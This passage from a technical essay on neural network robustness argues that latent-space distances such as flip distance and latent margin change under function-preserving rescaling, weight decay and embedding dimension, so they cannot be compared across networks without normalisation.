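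Uniform scaling multiplies every embedding by the same number $c$ and divides every weight vector by $c$. All Euclidean distances in the latent space and the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor grow by a factor of $c$, so the guaranteed input margin, $m(x)/L$, stays the same. Within the network, an image that was twice as far from the boundary as another is still twice as far.

Unequal scaling, which stretches some coordinates more than others, doesn't even preserve the ratios between distances. The earlier three-class head has $w_1 = (1,0,0)$, $w_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $w_3 = (-1,-1,0)$. If we multiply the second coordinate of every embedding by 10, the weight vectors must become $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0.1,0)$ and $(-1,-0.1,0)$ to keep the logits the same. The original image's embedding becomes $(3,10,2)$, and its logits are still 3, 1 and −4. The gap to class 2 is still 2, but the weight difference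 $(1,-0.1,0)$ has length 1.005, so the latent margin is 1.99 instead of 1.41. The attack moves the embedding by $(-1.5, 15, 4)$, a distance of 15.6 instead of 4.53.

| Change to the embedding | Original image | Perturbed image | Latent margin | Flip distance | Flip distance ÷ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | (1.5, 2.5, 6) | 1.41 | 4.53 | 3.2 |
| All coordinates × 10 | (30, 10, 20) | (15, 25, 60) | 14.1 | 45.3 | 3.2 |
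| Second coordinate × 10 | (3, 10, 2) | (1.5, 25, 6) | 1.99 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Third coordinate × 10 | (3, 1, 20) | (1.5, 2.5, 60) | 1.41 | 40.1 | 28.3 |

The four rows describe the same classifier under the same attack. In every row the original image has logits 3, 1 and −4 and the perturbed image has logits 1.5, 2.5 and −4.

Stretching the second coordinate barely increases the latent margin, because moving 2 units along the first coordinate still closes the gap between classes 1 and 2. The margin therefore can't exceed 2, however far the second coordinate is stretched. The flip distance has no such limit, because the attack's path runs partly along the second coordinate. Stretching the third coordinate, which the head ignores, doesn't change the margin but makes the flip distance almost nine times as long.

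Unequal scaling can also reverse the ranking of two images by latent margin. Suppose two images have embeddings $(5,1,0)$ and $(4,-1,0)$, both in class 1. Their latent margins are 2.83 and 3.13, so the second image seems safer. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes the margins to 3.98 and 3.50, so the first seems safer. The logit margins stay at 4 and 5. Margin consistency, as Ngnawé and colleagues define it, uses the logit margin, so this problem does not affect it.

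### How a network absorbs the change

Replacing $z$ by $Az$ might seem to require an extra layer. In many networks, new values for the existing weights are enough, because a ReLU unit passes positive factors straight through:

$$\text{ReLU}(\tau u) = \tau\,\text{ReLU}(u) \quad\text{for every } \tau > 0.$$

Suppose the embedding's $j$-th number comes from a ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $\tau_j$ multiplies its output by $\tau_j$. Dividing the $j$-th entry of every class's weight vector by $\tau_j$ then restores the logits. In the three-class example, the second unit's output goes from 1 to 10, and class 2's weight on that output goes from 1 to 0.1.

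*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) writes this rescaling for a whole layer. Let $a$ be the layer's output, $W$ the next layer's weight matrix and $D$ a diagonal matrix of positive factors. Then $(WD^{-1})(Da) = Wa$, so the next layer's weighted sums are unchanged. The rescaled network has the same architecture as the original.

A linear embedding layer, with no activation function, can absorb any invertible $A$, because multiplying its weight matrix and biases by $A$ gives another linear layer. A ReLU layer can't absorb every $A$, because its outputs are never negative and a rotation could make some of them negative.

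The ConvNet in the galaxy study appears to have a linear 256-number embedding layer. Ćiprijanović and colleagues list a ReLU activation for each of its three convolutional layers but none for the embedding layer. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 10, and dividing the head's 768 weights by 10, would raise the mean flip distance after ordinary training from 3.1 to 31, well above the ordinary ResNet18's 16.8. Every galaxy would keep its label, and the same one-pixel changes would still cause misclassifications.

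### Rescaling trained networks

Armenta, Judge and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Teleportation*, apply this idea to every layer at once. They give each neuron $a$ a nonzero factor $\tau_a$ and replace the weight $w_{ab}$ of the connection from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$ by

$$v_{ab} = \frac{\tau_b}{\tau_a}\,w_{ab}.$$

The rescaling multiplies each neuron's output by its own factor, and the next layer's weights divide that factor out. The input, output and bias neurons have a factor of 1, so the network computes the same function.

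To keep the architecture intact, all the neurons in one feature map of a convolutional layer must share a factor, as must neurons joined by a residual connection, a shortcut that adds an earlier layer's output to a later one. Batch normalisation standardises each feature and then applies a learned scale and shift, which absorb the factors. ReLU units need no change if the factors are positive. For any other activation function $f$, the new unit computes $\tau f(x/\tau)$.

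The team checked this on a small fully connected network, which they teleported 100 times. The weights changed by 0.08 on average, compared with a typical weight size of 0.18, while the loss changed by about $10^{-10}$, which is rounding error. They also teleported a ResNet18 trained on handwritten digits, and its internal feature maps looked very different afterwards.

Armenta later tested whether standard tools for comparing embeddings can identify a teleported network as the same network. Armenta teleported three networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet) 50 times each, drawing every factor at random between 0 and 2, and compared the old and new embeddings of 25,000 images.

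One of the tools was the Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains between two sets of embeddings after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. It was 30% of its maximum for ResNet-152, 29% for DenseNet-121 and 23% for GoogLeNet. A tool that treated the networks as identical would have given 0.

Armenta ran nine measures, and eight returned a usable value. Seven of these compare embeddings, and none gave a perfect match. The eighth compares the networks' outputs and gave almost exactly 0, which confirms that teleportation had preserved the function. Raw CCA and PWCCA, two well-known measures that Armenta left out, would have given a perfect match, since invertible linear changes don't affect them.

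Several of the measures came close to perfect agreement, and those for which 1 is perfect gave values between 0.84 and 0.97. One of these, CKA, gave 0.90 to 0.94 for a network and its teleported copy but only 0.36 to 0.54 for two different architectures, so it could still be used to identify the matching pairs. The mismatch also depends on the factors chosen. Factors drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 move an embedding by roughly 58% of its length, and factors closer to 1 would move it less.

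Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. The squared distance between two embeddings is a sum with one term per unit. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling can give these terms any positive weights without changing the function the network computes.

They illustrate the consequences with small networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. For each network, they tabulate the dot products between the hidden representations of every pair of inputs. These tables can be nearly uncorrelated for two networks that compute the same function, and highly correlated for two that compute different functions.

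### What sets the scale during training

A trained network does have some particular scale, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Take one ReLU unit in the penultimate layer. Let $v$ be the vector of its incoming weights and bias, and let $u$ be the vector of weights with which the head reads its output. Multiplying $v$ by $\tau$ and dividing $u$ by $\tau$ doesn't change the loss $L$. The slope of the loss in that direction is therefore zero:

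$$v\cdot\nabla_v L - u\cdot\nabla_u L = 0.$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, $\|v\|^2$ changes at a rate of $-2\,v\cdot\nabla_v L$ and $\|u\|^2$ at a rate of $-2\,u\cdot\nabla_u L$. These rates are equal, so the difference $\|v\|^2 - \|u\|^2$ stays constant. If $v$ starts much longer than $u$, training preserves that imbalance.

Experiments fit this calculation. Armenta and colleagues measured the angle between the training gradient and very small teleportations in four types of network, and found the angles sharply concentrated at 90°, even for random data with random labels. They add that this stops being true when the loss includes a penalty on the weights, because the loss then depends on the weights as well as the output.

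Weight decay is a penalty of this kind. If it adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|v\|^2 + \|u\|^2)$ to the loss, and $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the difference between the two squared lengths shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Stronger decay or longer training therefore removes more of the imbalance left by the initial weights. Given enough time, $v$ and $u$ end up equally long, which is the division of the scale that minimizes the penalty.

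Among networks with exactly the same outputs, weight decay would eventually select the same embedding scale for any $\lambda > 0$. But weaker decay can lengthen embeddings by letting the logits grow. Multiplying every logit by 3 makes the network more confident without changing any predicted label. Once a network labels all its training images correctly, greater confidence still lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the weights tend to grow until the added penalty exceeds the reduction in loss or training stops.

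Penalising the weights also indirectly penalises long embeddings. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) points out that, for inputs of limited size, the weights of all the layers together limit the size of the embeddings. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) studies the equilibrium length that embeddings approach under neural collapse, and relates it to depth, activation function and regularisation, including weight decay.

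Normalisation layers do not always fix the scale of an embedding. Batch normalisation gives each feature a variance of 1, which removes the scale of the incoming weights, but then multiplies the feature by a learned number that can take any value. The position of the layer also matters. In the galaxy study's ConvNet, batch normalisation comes before the layer that computes the embedding, so the weights of that layer can still stretch the embedding freely.

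### Weight decay in the galaxy study

Ćiprijanović and colleagues used ten times less weight decay for domain adaptation (0.0001) than for ordinary training (0.001), so part of the increase in ResNet18's flip distance may be a change of scale unrelated to robustness. This is an inference from the training settings and has not been measured.

Weight decay may have done little to balance the layers, because the learning rate was only 0.00001. With about 24,600 training images in batches of 128, a full run of 100 epochs has roughly 19,000 steps, so $t$, the learning rate times the number of steps, is about 0.19. In plain gradient descent, a weight decay of 0.001 would then reduce the imbalance between two layers by just 0.04%.

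But the team used the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If the loss hardly depends on a weight, most of its gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam scales this tiny gradient up to a nearly full-sized step. Over 100 epochs, such a weight could shrink by up to about 0.19, which is a lot for a layer with thousands of inputs per unit. A tenfold change in the penalty changes how many weights are affected this way. The effect could therefore be large or negligible, and we can't tell which from the settings alone.

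A uniform stretch of the embedding would multiply flip distances and noise displacements by the same factor, so the published distances give a rough idea of how much a stretch could explain. In ConvNet, the mean flip distance grew by a factor of 1.32 and the mean noise displacement by 1.24, so a stretch could account for most of the increase in flip distance, although the medians agree less well (1.29 and 1.10). In ResNet18, the factors were 2.27 and 1.47. If the whole embedding had stretched by 1.47, the flip distance would still have grown by a further factor of 1.54 for other reasons. Noise displacement is only a crude measure of stretch, however, because domain adaptation is supposed to move the noisy images.

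A proper test would train both architectures with both methods at both levels of weight decay, using several random seeds for each of the eight combinations. If ordinary training with the weaker decay also produced longer flip distances, but the one-pixel attack succeeded as often and as quickly as before, the extra distance would be an effect of weight decay and not of robustness. Equal weight decay wouldn't guarantee equal scales, since the MMD term and the length of training can also stretch an embedding.

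One check that needs no retraining is to measure the average latent-space distance between pairs of unperturbed galaxies in the ordinary and adapted networks. If domain adaptation increased this distance by about the same factor as the flip distance, roughly 2.3, the longer flip distances would be weak evidence of robustness.

### What a meaningful distance has to satisfy

Karasan draws a general rule from this problem: a statistic meant to describe what a model does must have the same value for every set of weights that gives the same function within the same architecture. The rule has a precedent in research on whether networks generalise better when their loss is flat around the trained weights, meaning that it changes little there. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues rescaled networks' weights in a way that changed this flatness but preserved the function, and therefore how well the network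 generalises.

Flip distance and latent margin fail Karasan's test. The input margin passes, because its definition mentions only images and labels.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, state the same requirement for generative models. Such a model draws a latent point $z$ and uses a network called a decoder to turn it into data, such as an image. Two models can produce the same distribution of images from different latent spaces, with some transformation $A$ that carries each point of one to the matching point of the other. A distance $d$ is identifiable, meaning that the data can determine it, only if

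$$d(z_1, z_2) = d(A(z_1), A(z_2))$$

for every such $A$. Here $A$ can bend the space as well as stretch it.

A distance can pass this test without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 when two points coincide and 1 otherwise. No transformation changes it, but it can't be used to tell how far apart two distinct points are.

They prove that Euclidean distance in the latent space fails unless the decoder's outputs form a surface with no curvature. Their alternative is the geodesic distance. Decoding every point on a path between two latent points gives a path through the space of images, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such image path. Stretching the latent space changes the coordinates of the latent path but not the images along it, so the length stays the same. This method requires solving an optimisation problem for every pair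 of points, and someone still has to choose how to measure distance between images.

A classifier has no decoder, so this solution doesn't carry over directly. The requirement does.

### Does training choose a scale anyway?

The rescaled networks are artificial, since nobody multiplies one coordinate of an embedding by 10 after training a classifier. If training reliably produced the same network from each set of equivalent networks, that network's distances could be meaningful even though the others would give different distances.

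Theiss and colleagues give the best theoretical support for this objection. They show that, under certain conditions, all networks that compute the same function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same distances between their hidden representations, whatever their width. Units that the output doesn't use disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The XOR networks used to demonstrate the ambiguity meet these conditions, so requiring this minimum removes the ambiguity in them. Braun and colleagues prove a similar result for two-layer linear networks, where the minimum-norm solution is unique up to rotation and reflection.

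Even without weight decay, gradient descent tends towards particular solutions. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) analyses a simplified model in which training adjusts the embeddings directly, and proves that training moves towards a solution of a minimum-norm problem. Armenta and colleagues found that teleporting a network once, right after initialisation, generally made it train faster. Networks with identical outputs can therefore train differently.

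These results make it unlikely that trained networks differ as much as randomly rescaled ones, but they don't make distances comparable across networks. The minimum-norm rule fixes the distances for a given set of outputs, whereas robustness depends only on the labels. In Theiss and colleagues' formula, multiplying all of a network's outputs by 4 doubles every distance between its hidden representations without changing any label or input margin. So two classifiers could follow the rule perfectly, agree on every image, and still have flip distances that differ by a factor of two.

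Real training may also stop well short of the minimum, and the theorems cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 copies of a generative model from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each copy. They did this once with handwritten digits and once with photographs of faces. Relative to their average, Euclidean distances varied more between copies than geodesic distances did, and the gap was large compared with chance ($t$ = −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces). Retraining alone therefore changed Euclidean distances, without any deliberate rescaling. The galaxy study used only one seed, so it has no comparable figure for flip distance.

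## How latent dimension and network size affect distances

Two networks can also differ in embedding dimension and number of weights. Both galaxy networks of Ćiprijanović and colleagues have 256-dimensional embeddings, but after ordinary training the mean flip distance was 5.4 times as long in ResNet18 as in ConvNet.

### Why more dimensions mean longer distances

Suppose an embedding has $d$ coordinates that vary independently from image to image, each with variance $\sigma^2$. For two images with embeddings $z$ and $u$, the difference in any one coordinate has mean 0 and variance $2\sigma^2$, because the variances of independent quantities add. The squared distance is the sum of $d$ squared differences, so

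$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-u\|^2 = 2d\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the typical distance is $\sqrt{2d}$. This is about 22.6 for 256 dimensions, 32 for 512 and 64 for 2,048, even though each coordinate has the same spread in all three cases.

Displacements can grow with dimension in the same way. A perturbation that moves every coordinate by 0.1 moves a 256-dimensional embedding by 1.6 and a 2,048-dimensional one by 4.5. If it moves only ten coordinates by 0.1, both embeddings move equally far. Flip distance therefore grows with dimension only if the larger layer spreads the change over more coordinates.

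### Why distances become more alike

As the dimension rises, distances also vary less relative to their average. With normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/d}$ times its mean. The standard deviation of the distance itself stays at about $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. The table gives approximate distances from a typical point to 1,000 others when $\sigma = 1$.

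| Dimensions | Average distance | Nearest point | Farthest point | Farthest ÷ nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22.6 | 20 | 25 | 1.28 |
| 512 | 32 | 29 | 35 | 1.19 |
| 2,048 | 64 | 61 | 67 | 1.09 |

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a general version of this result in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. Their condition is that the variance of the distances, each divided by the average distance, tends to zero as the dimension grows. When this holds, the probability that the farthest point's distance is within any chosen percentage of the nearest point's distance approaches 1. Independent coordinates satisfy the condition, and so do some strongly correlated ones. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

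Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001) showed in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* that the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, preserves more contrast than Euclidean distance. With ten random points in 20 dimensions, it gave a larger relative gap in 97.1% of trials. But Manhattan distance, like the L-infinity norm, depends on the choice of axes.

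When distances are this similar, moving an embedding slightly can change which image is its nearest neighbour. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that retrieve documents by their embeddings. A robustness test that measures whether an attacked image keeps its nearest neighbours could therefore give different results in 256 and 2,048 dimensions for purely geometric reasons. Flip distance avoids this problem because it compares an image only with its own altered copy.

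Nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimensions. Beyer and colleagues point out that if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, the members of that cluster are clearly nearer than everything else. A well-trained classifier groups its embeddings by class in roughly this way, so the nearest class may be obvious even though the nearest image within it is not.

The other exception is data with few degrees of freedom. Beyer and colleagues generated points whose coordinates were all fixed mixtures of the same two random numbers. The contrast between near and far points stayed about the same as in two dimensions, however many coordinates they added. The distances would still grow, since every added coordinate contributes to the sum of squares. An embedding can therefore show either growth or bunching without the other.

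### Why dividing by the square root of the dimension is not enough

An obvious correction is to divide every distance by $\sqrt{d}$. This replaces Euclidean length with the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) uses to study how networks change with width. If the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the typical distance becomes $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ regardless of $d$.

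A 256-dimensional embedding can be enlarged to 1,024 dimensions without changing any logit. One way is to include four copies of every coordinate and divide the head's weights by four. Another is to append 768 constant coordinates that the head ignores.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Typical distance | Distance ÷ $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 256 | 22.6 | 1.41 |
| Four copies of each coordinate | 1,024 | 45.3 | 1.41 |
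| 768 constant coordinates added | 1,024 | 22.6 | 0.71 |

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ corrects the distances when the extra coordinates are copies, but when they are constant, it halves distances that were already comparable. The right correction depends on what the extra coordinates contain, so it can't be chosen from $d$ alone.

### Effective dimension

A better description starts with the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along $d$ perpendicular directions. The participation ratio, as *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines it for hidden activations, is

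$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $d$ if all directions have the same variance and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. For example, if a four-dimensional embedding has variances 9, 4, 1 and 0, the variances add up to 14 and their squares to 98, so the participation ratio is $14^2/98 = 2$. The variance is as concentrated as if it were split equally between two directions. Appending constant coordinates adds only zeros to both sums, so the ratio stays at 2.

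The participation ratio determines how strongly distances bunch together. For normally distributed embeddings, the standard deviation of the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/\text{PR}}$ times its mean. The earlier formula, $\sqrt{2/d}$, is the special case in which every direction has equal variance.

But the expected squared distance, $2\sum_i \lambda_i$, depends only on the total variance, which the participation ratio doesn't determine. In the example, the typical distance is $\sqrt{28} \approx 5.3$. Doubling every embedding would double this distance but leave the participation ratio at 2, so dividing distances by $\sqrt{\text{PR}}$ wouldn't put two networks on the same scale either.

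Trained networks often use far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) cites measurements in convolutional networks where a layer's intrinsic dimension, a related quantity, was about ten times lower than its nominal dimension. Concentration may still be a problem, since approximate nearest-neighbour search degraded even at 32 dimensions in the paper's own experiments. In the extreme case, neural collapse leaves at most $K-1$ directions for $K$ classes, so a fully collapsed galaxy classifier would use only two of its 256 dimensions.

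The training method also affects how much of a wider layer a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks of different widths to add numbers modulo 31, and used the participation ratio to count the neurons taking part in the calculation rather than covariance directions. With the reference learning rule, the effective number of neurons rose from 30 in a layer of 32 to only 332 in a layer of 2,048. A rule that equalised learning across neurons raised the number in the wider layer to 2,046. Test accuracy was at least 96% throughout, so accuracy alone would not show how much of the layer was in use.

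Estimating the participation ratio requires many images. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives an approximation in which using $P$ images adds roughly $1/P$ to the reciprocal of the estimate if all images produce responses of similar size. With the 136 images used for ResNet18's flip distances, a true value of 100 would be estimated as about 58. The ratio also gives little weight to directions with small variance, although the head may use one of them to separate two classes.

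### Parameter count

None of the distance formulas includes the number of parameters, which can change a great deal without affecting the embedding's dimension or initial scale. In the galaxy study's ConvNet, the embedding layer has 4,608 inputs and 1,179,904 parameters. Another pooling step before this layer, merging each two-by-two block of values, would leave 1,152 inputs and about 295,000 parameters. Common initialisation schemes give each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Each embedding coordinate would then sum a quarter as many terms, each with four times the variance, so the initial distances would be about the same if the inputs had the same typical size as before.

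Parameter count can still correlate with distance because larger networks tend to be wider or deeper. ResNet18 has about nine times as many parameters as ConvNet, but it also has more layers, residual connections and a different arrangement of normalisation layers. With only two architectures, the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

Nor does one scale factor convert distances in ConvNet into distances in ResNet18:

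| Change to the image | Training | ResNet18 mean ÷ ConvNet mean |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | Ordinary | 5.4 |
| More noise | Ordinary | 3.0 |
| One-pixel attack | Domain adaptation | 9.3 |
| More noise | Domain adaptation | 3.6 |

A uniform stretch would give about the same ratio for both kinds of perturbation, so the networks must also respond differently to them. Some of the gap may come from the attack overshooting by different amounts.

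### What theory predicts for wider networks

The latent dimension is the width of the penultimate layer, meaning the number of units in it. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied how to adjust a network's initial weights and learning rate as its layers get wider. For a layer of width $n$, they write the weights as $W = n^{-a}w$, draw the initial entries of $w$ with standard deviation $n^{-b}$, and set the learning rate in proportion to $n^{-c}$. The exponents $a$ and $b$ can differ between layers.

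Yang and Hu proved that when the initialisation and learning rate keep training stable, an infinitely wide network that learns does so in one of two ways. Either training changes the embeddings, or the network learns its task while the embeddings stay essentially where the random initial weights put them. Standard initialisation leads to the second outcome when the learning rate is small enough for stable training, so latent distances would mostly reflect the random initial weights. Networks of ordinary width do change their embeddings under standard initialisation, but they approach this limit as they widen.

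Yang and Hu also found that the coordinates of a very wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution, even during training. The distance between any given pair of images therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. The coordinates may still vary together from image to image, so the effective dimension could stay small as distances grow, as in the example with two random numbers.

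Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, give a simpler rule for keeping embeddings trainable at any width. If layer $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ units, the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector should scale as

$$\|W_\ell\|_* \propto \sqrt{\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\ell-1}}},$$

and each training update should scale in the same way. A vector of length about $\sqrt{n_{\ell-1}}$ then leaves the layer with length about $\sqrt{n_\ell}$. Each number in the embedding keeps a typical size that doesn't depend on width, and the whole embedding grows as $\sqrt{n}$.

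Under this rule, multiplying the stretch factors of successive layers cancels the intermediate widths, so the upper bound on the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant $L$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the latent dimension. The head's weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the same logit gap corresponds to a latent margin at least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Making every hidden layer four times as wide would therefore double both the margin and the bound on $L$, and the guaranteed input margin, $m(x)/L$, would stay about the same.

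With standard initialisation, by contrast, the weight vectors in the head start with about the same length at every width. A given logit gap therefore corresponds to the same latent margin in wide and narrow networks, although the embeddings are longer in wide ones. These rules describe growth with width and leave out constants that depend on depth, data and training, so they can't predict the ratio between two particular architectures, such as ConvNet and ResNet18.

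### Measured embedding lengths

Measurements in trained networks often don't grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, fully connected networks trained on MNIST had an average embedding length, at the point of collapse, of 1.24 at width 128, 1.13 at width 256 and 1.08 at the standard width of 512. Under the square-root rule, the length would have doubled between widths 128 and 512. These networks finished training with a squared-error loss and weight decay, which together pull embeddings towards a particular length. When the experimenters multiplied the embeddings by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, the length returned to the same value. Under cross-entropy alone, the embeddings remained roughly ten times as long and didn't fully collapse.

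Architecture mattered much more than width. On MNIST, ResNet-20's embeddings were about 5.6 times as long as those of the fully connected network. In its usual form, ResNet-20 has a 64-dimensional embedding and about 0.3 million parameters, compared with 512 dimensions and about 1.5 million parameters for the fully connected network. If embedding length simply increased with dimension or parameter count, the fully connected network would have had the longer embeddings. The difference between architectures also depended on the dataset, and was as small as 23% on one of the three tested.

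Language models of similar size can also have latent vectors of very different lengths. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) found final-layer vectors with lengths of about 140 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's vectors are more than twice as long, although they have fewer dimensions (3,584 compared with 4,096).

*Learnable Multipliers* (2026) tracked language models with widths from 128 to 4,096 during training. The outputs of internal layers kept growing, by amounts that differed with width, while the outputs that set the scale of the logits levelled off at about the same size for all widths. The paper attributes the internal growth to normalisation layers, which remove any overall scaling of the signal and so let its length drift.

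### Depth and residual connections

A residual block adds its output to its input, while a plain layer replaces its input. If a vector starts with length 1 and each of eight blocks adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the running total, the final length is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Blocks whose outputs are proportional to their inputs can make the length grow exponentially.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured how much the length of the running total grew across the layers analysed in three language models. It rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and Qwen3 about 8 billion, yet their growth factors are almost equal.

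Depth also affects how much a network can amplify changes to its input. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) found that the Lipschitz constant of a randomly initialised fully connected network rises exponentially with depth and falls as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) found a similar exponential rise with depth in small networks trained on synthetic data, where width had a much weaker effect.

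Initial values predict the trained network's values poorly, however. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the largest local stretch at any training example, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Training multiplied this bound by 63 at width 256 and by 40 at width 65,536. In a separate series of networks, the constant followed a double-descent pattern as width increased, peaking at an intermediate width and then falling. All these figures cover the whole network, including the head as well as the feature extractor.

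Greater depth might therefore lengthen flip distances by amplifying every change to the image. But neither depth nor parameter count determines the amount of amplification, so it has to be measured in each network.

### The same perturbation budget in different latent spaces

In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting vector to a server, which runs the rest. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, considered an attacker who alters this vector on its way to the server. The attacker changes the output of an intermediate layer, usually well before the penultimate one, and can create vectors that no image would produce.

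They gave every attack the same budget $\varepsilon$, whatever the size of the vector. For L2 attacks, $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared change per number, so a vector with $t$ numbers can move by up to

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon t}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 10 for a vector of 10,000 numbers and 20 for one of 40,000. L-infinity attacks can change each number by up to $\varepsilon$, so the maximum L2 distance they can move the vector also grows as $\sqrt{t}$.

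The team tested 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. Attacks on deeper layers succeeded less often. The table gives the success rates of PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.003$.

| Point of attack | VGG16 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| First feature map | 50.3% | 65.5% |
| Third feature map | 22.3% | 43.1% |
| Last feature map | 6.5% | 1.6% |

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues conclude that deeper representations are more robust. Their theorem assumes that the attacks cause the same loss of information, but an equal $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee this. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but values in latent space have no fixed range, as the team acknowledge. If values in the last feature map are typically ten times as large as those in the first, the same $\varepsilon$ is proportionally a tenth as large there. Rescaling a layer could therefore make it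 look more robust to this attack without changing the network's function.

The researchers also varied the size of the transmitted vector by adding a compression layer to ResNet152. With 12 channels, accuracy fell only from 78.31% to 77.47%, and attacks succeeded less often than on the original network. Some of that improvement could come from the attacks' L2 limit, which is smaller for a smaller vector. With three channels, accuracy fell to 70.01%, and most attacks succeeded more often than with 12, even though the L2 limit was half as large. A smaller latent space therefore isn't always harder to attack. They attribute the reversal to the loss of accuracy.

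## Normalising and aligning embeddings before comparing them

Neither dimension nor parameter count gives the scale of an embedding, so anyone comparing two networks has to measure it from the embeddings. Normalisation divides a distance by another length measured in the same network. Alignment uses images that both networks have processed to fit a transformation that maps one network's embeddings onto the other's.

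Each normalisation or alignment method corrects for some differences between embeddings and leaves others. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list the ways in which two embeddings can differ and still count as equivalent. Besides rotation and scaling, these include shifts, which add the same vector to every embedding. A shift preserves the distances between embeddings but can change the angles between them.

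### Dividing by another distance in the same network

A simple way to normalise a flip distance is to divide it by the average distance between class means. Suppose the class means are on average 4 apart in one network and 12 apart in another, and the flip distances are 3 and 6. The second network has the longer flip distance but the smaller ratio, 0.5 against 0.75. Stretching either embedding tenfold multiplies both distances by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

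A fragile network and a robust one can still have the same ratio of latent margin to distance between class means. Under perfect neural collapse, this ratio is one half for every training image, and Su and colleagues found roughly this pattern after both ordinary and adversarial training. Normalising puts the margins in the same units, but it doesn't measure how far the feature extractor moves an embedding when the image changes.

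Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, divide by the overall spread of the embeddings instead. They add up the variances of all the coordinates and take the square root:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(z_j)}}$$

They chose this divisor because it cancels the uniform stretch that rescaling a ReLU network's layers can produce.

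Jiang and colleagues wanted to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones, rather than measure robustness. They estimated normalised margins at the input and in three hidden layers, summarised each layer's margins with a few statistics, and fitted a linear formula to results from many networks. The predictions correlated strongly with the true gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but margins from a single layer were not enough. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes simpler successors, including one that averages the normalised margins over all layers and another that takes the median margin of only the first or last layer.

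Jiang and colleagues plotted margins for three CIFAR-10 networks with test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The most accurate network had larger normalised margins in its hidden layers than the least accurate one, but slightly smaller margins at the input, where robustness to image changes is defined. Larger hidden-layer margins therefore may not indicate greater robustness, although the input margins are rough estimates because they rely on a linear approximation to the network.

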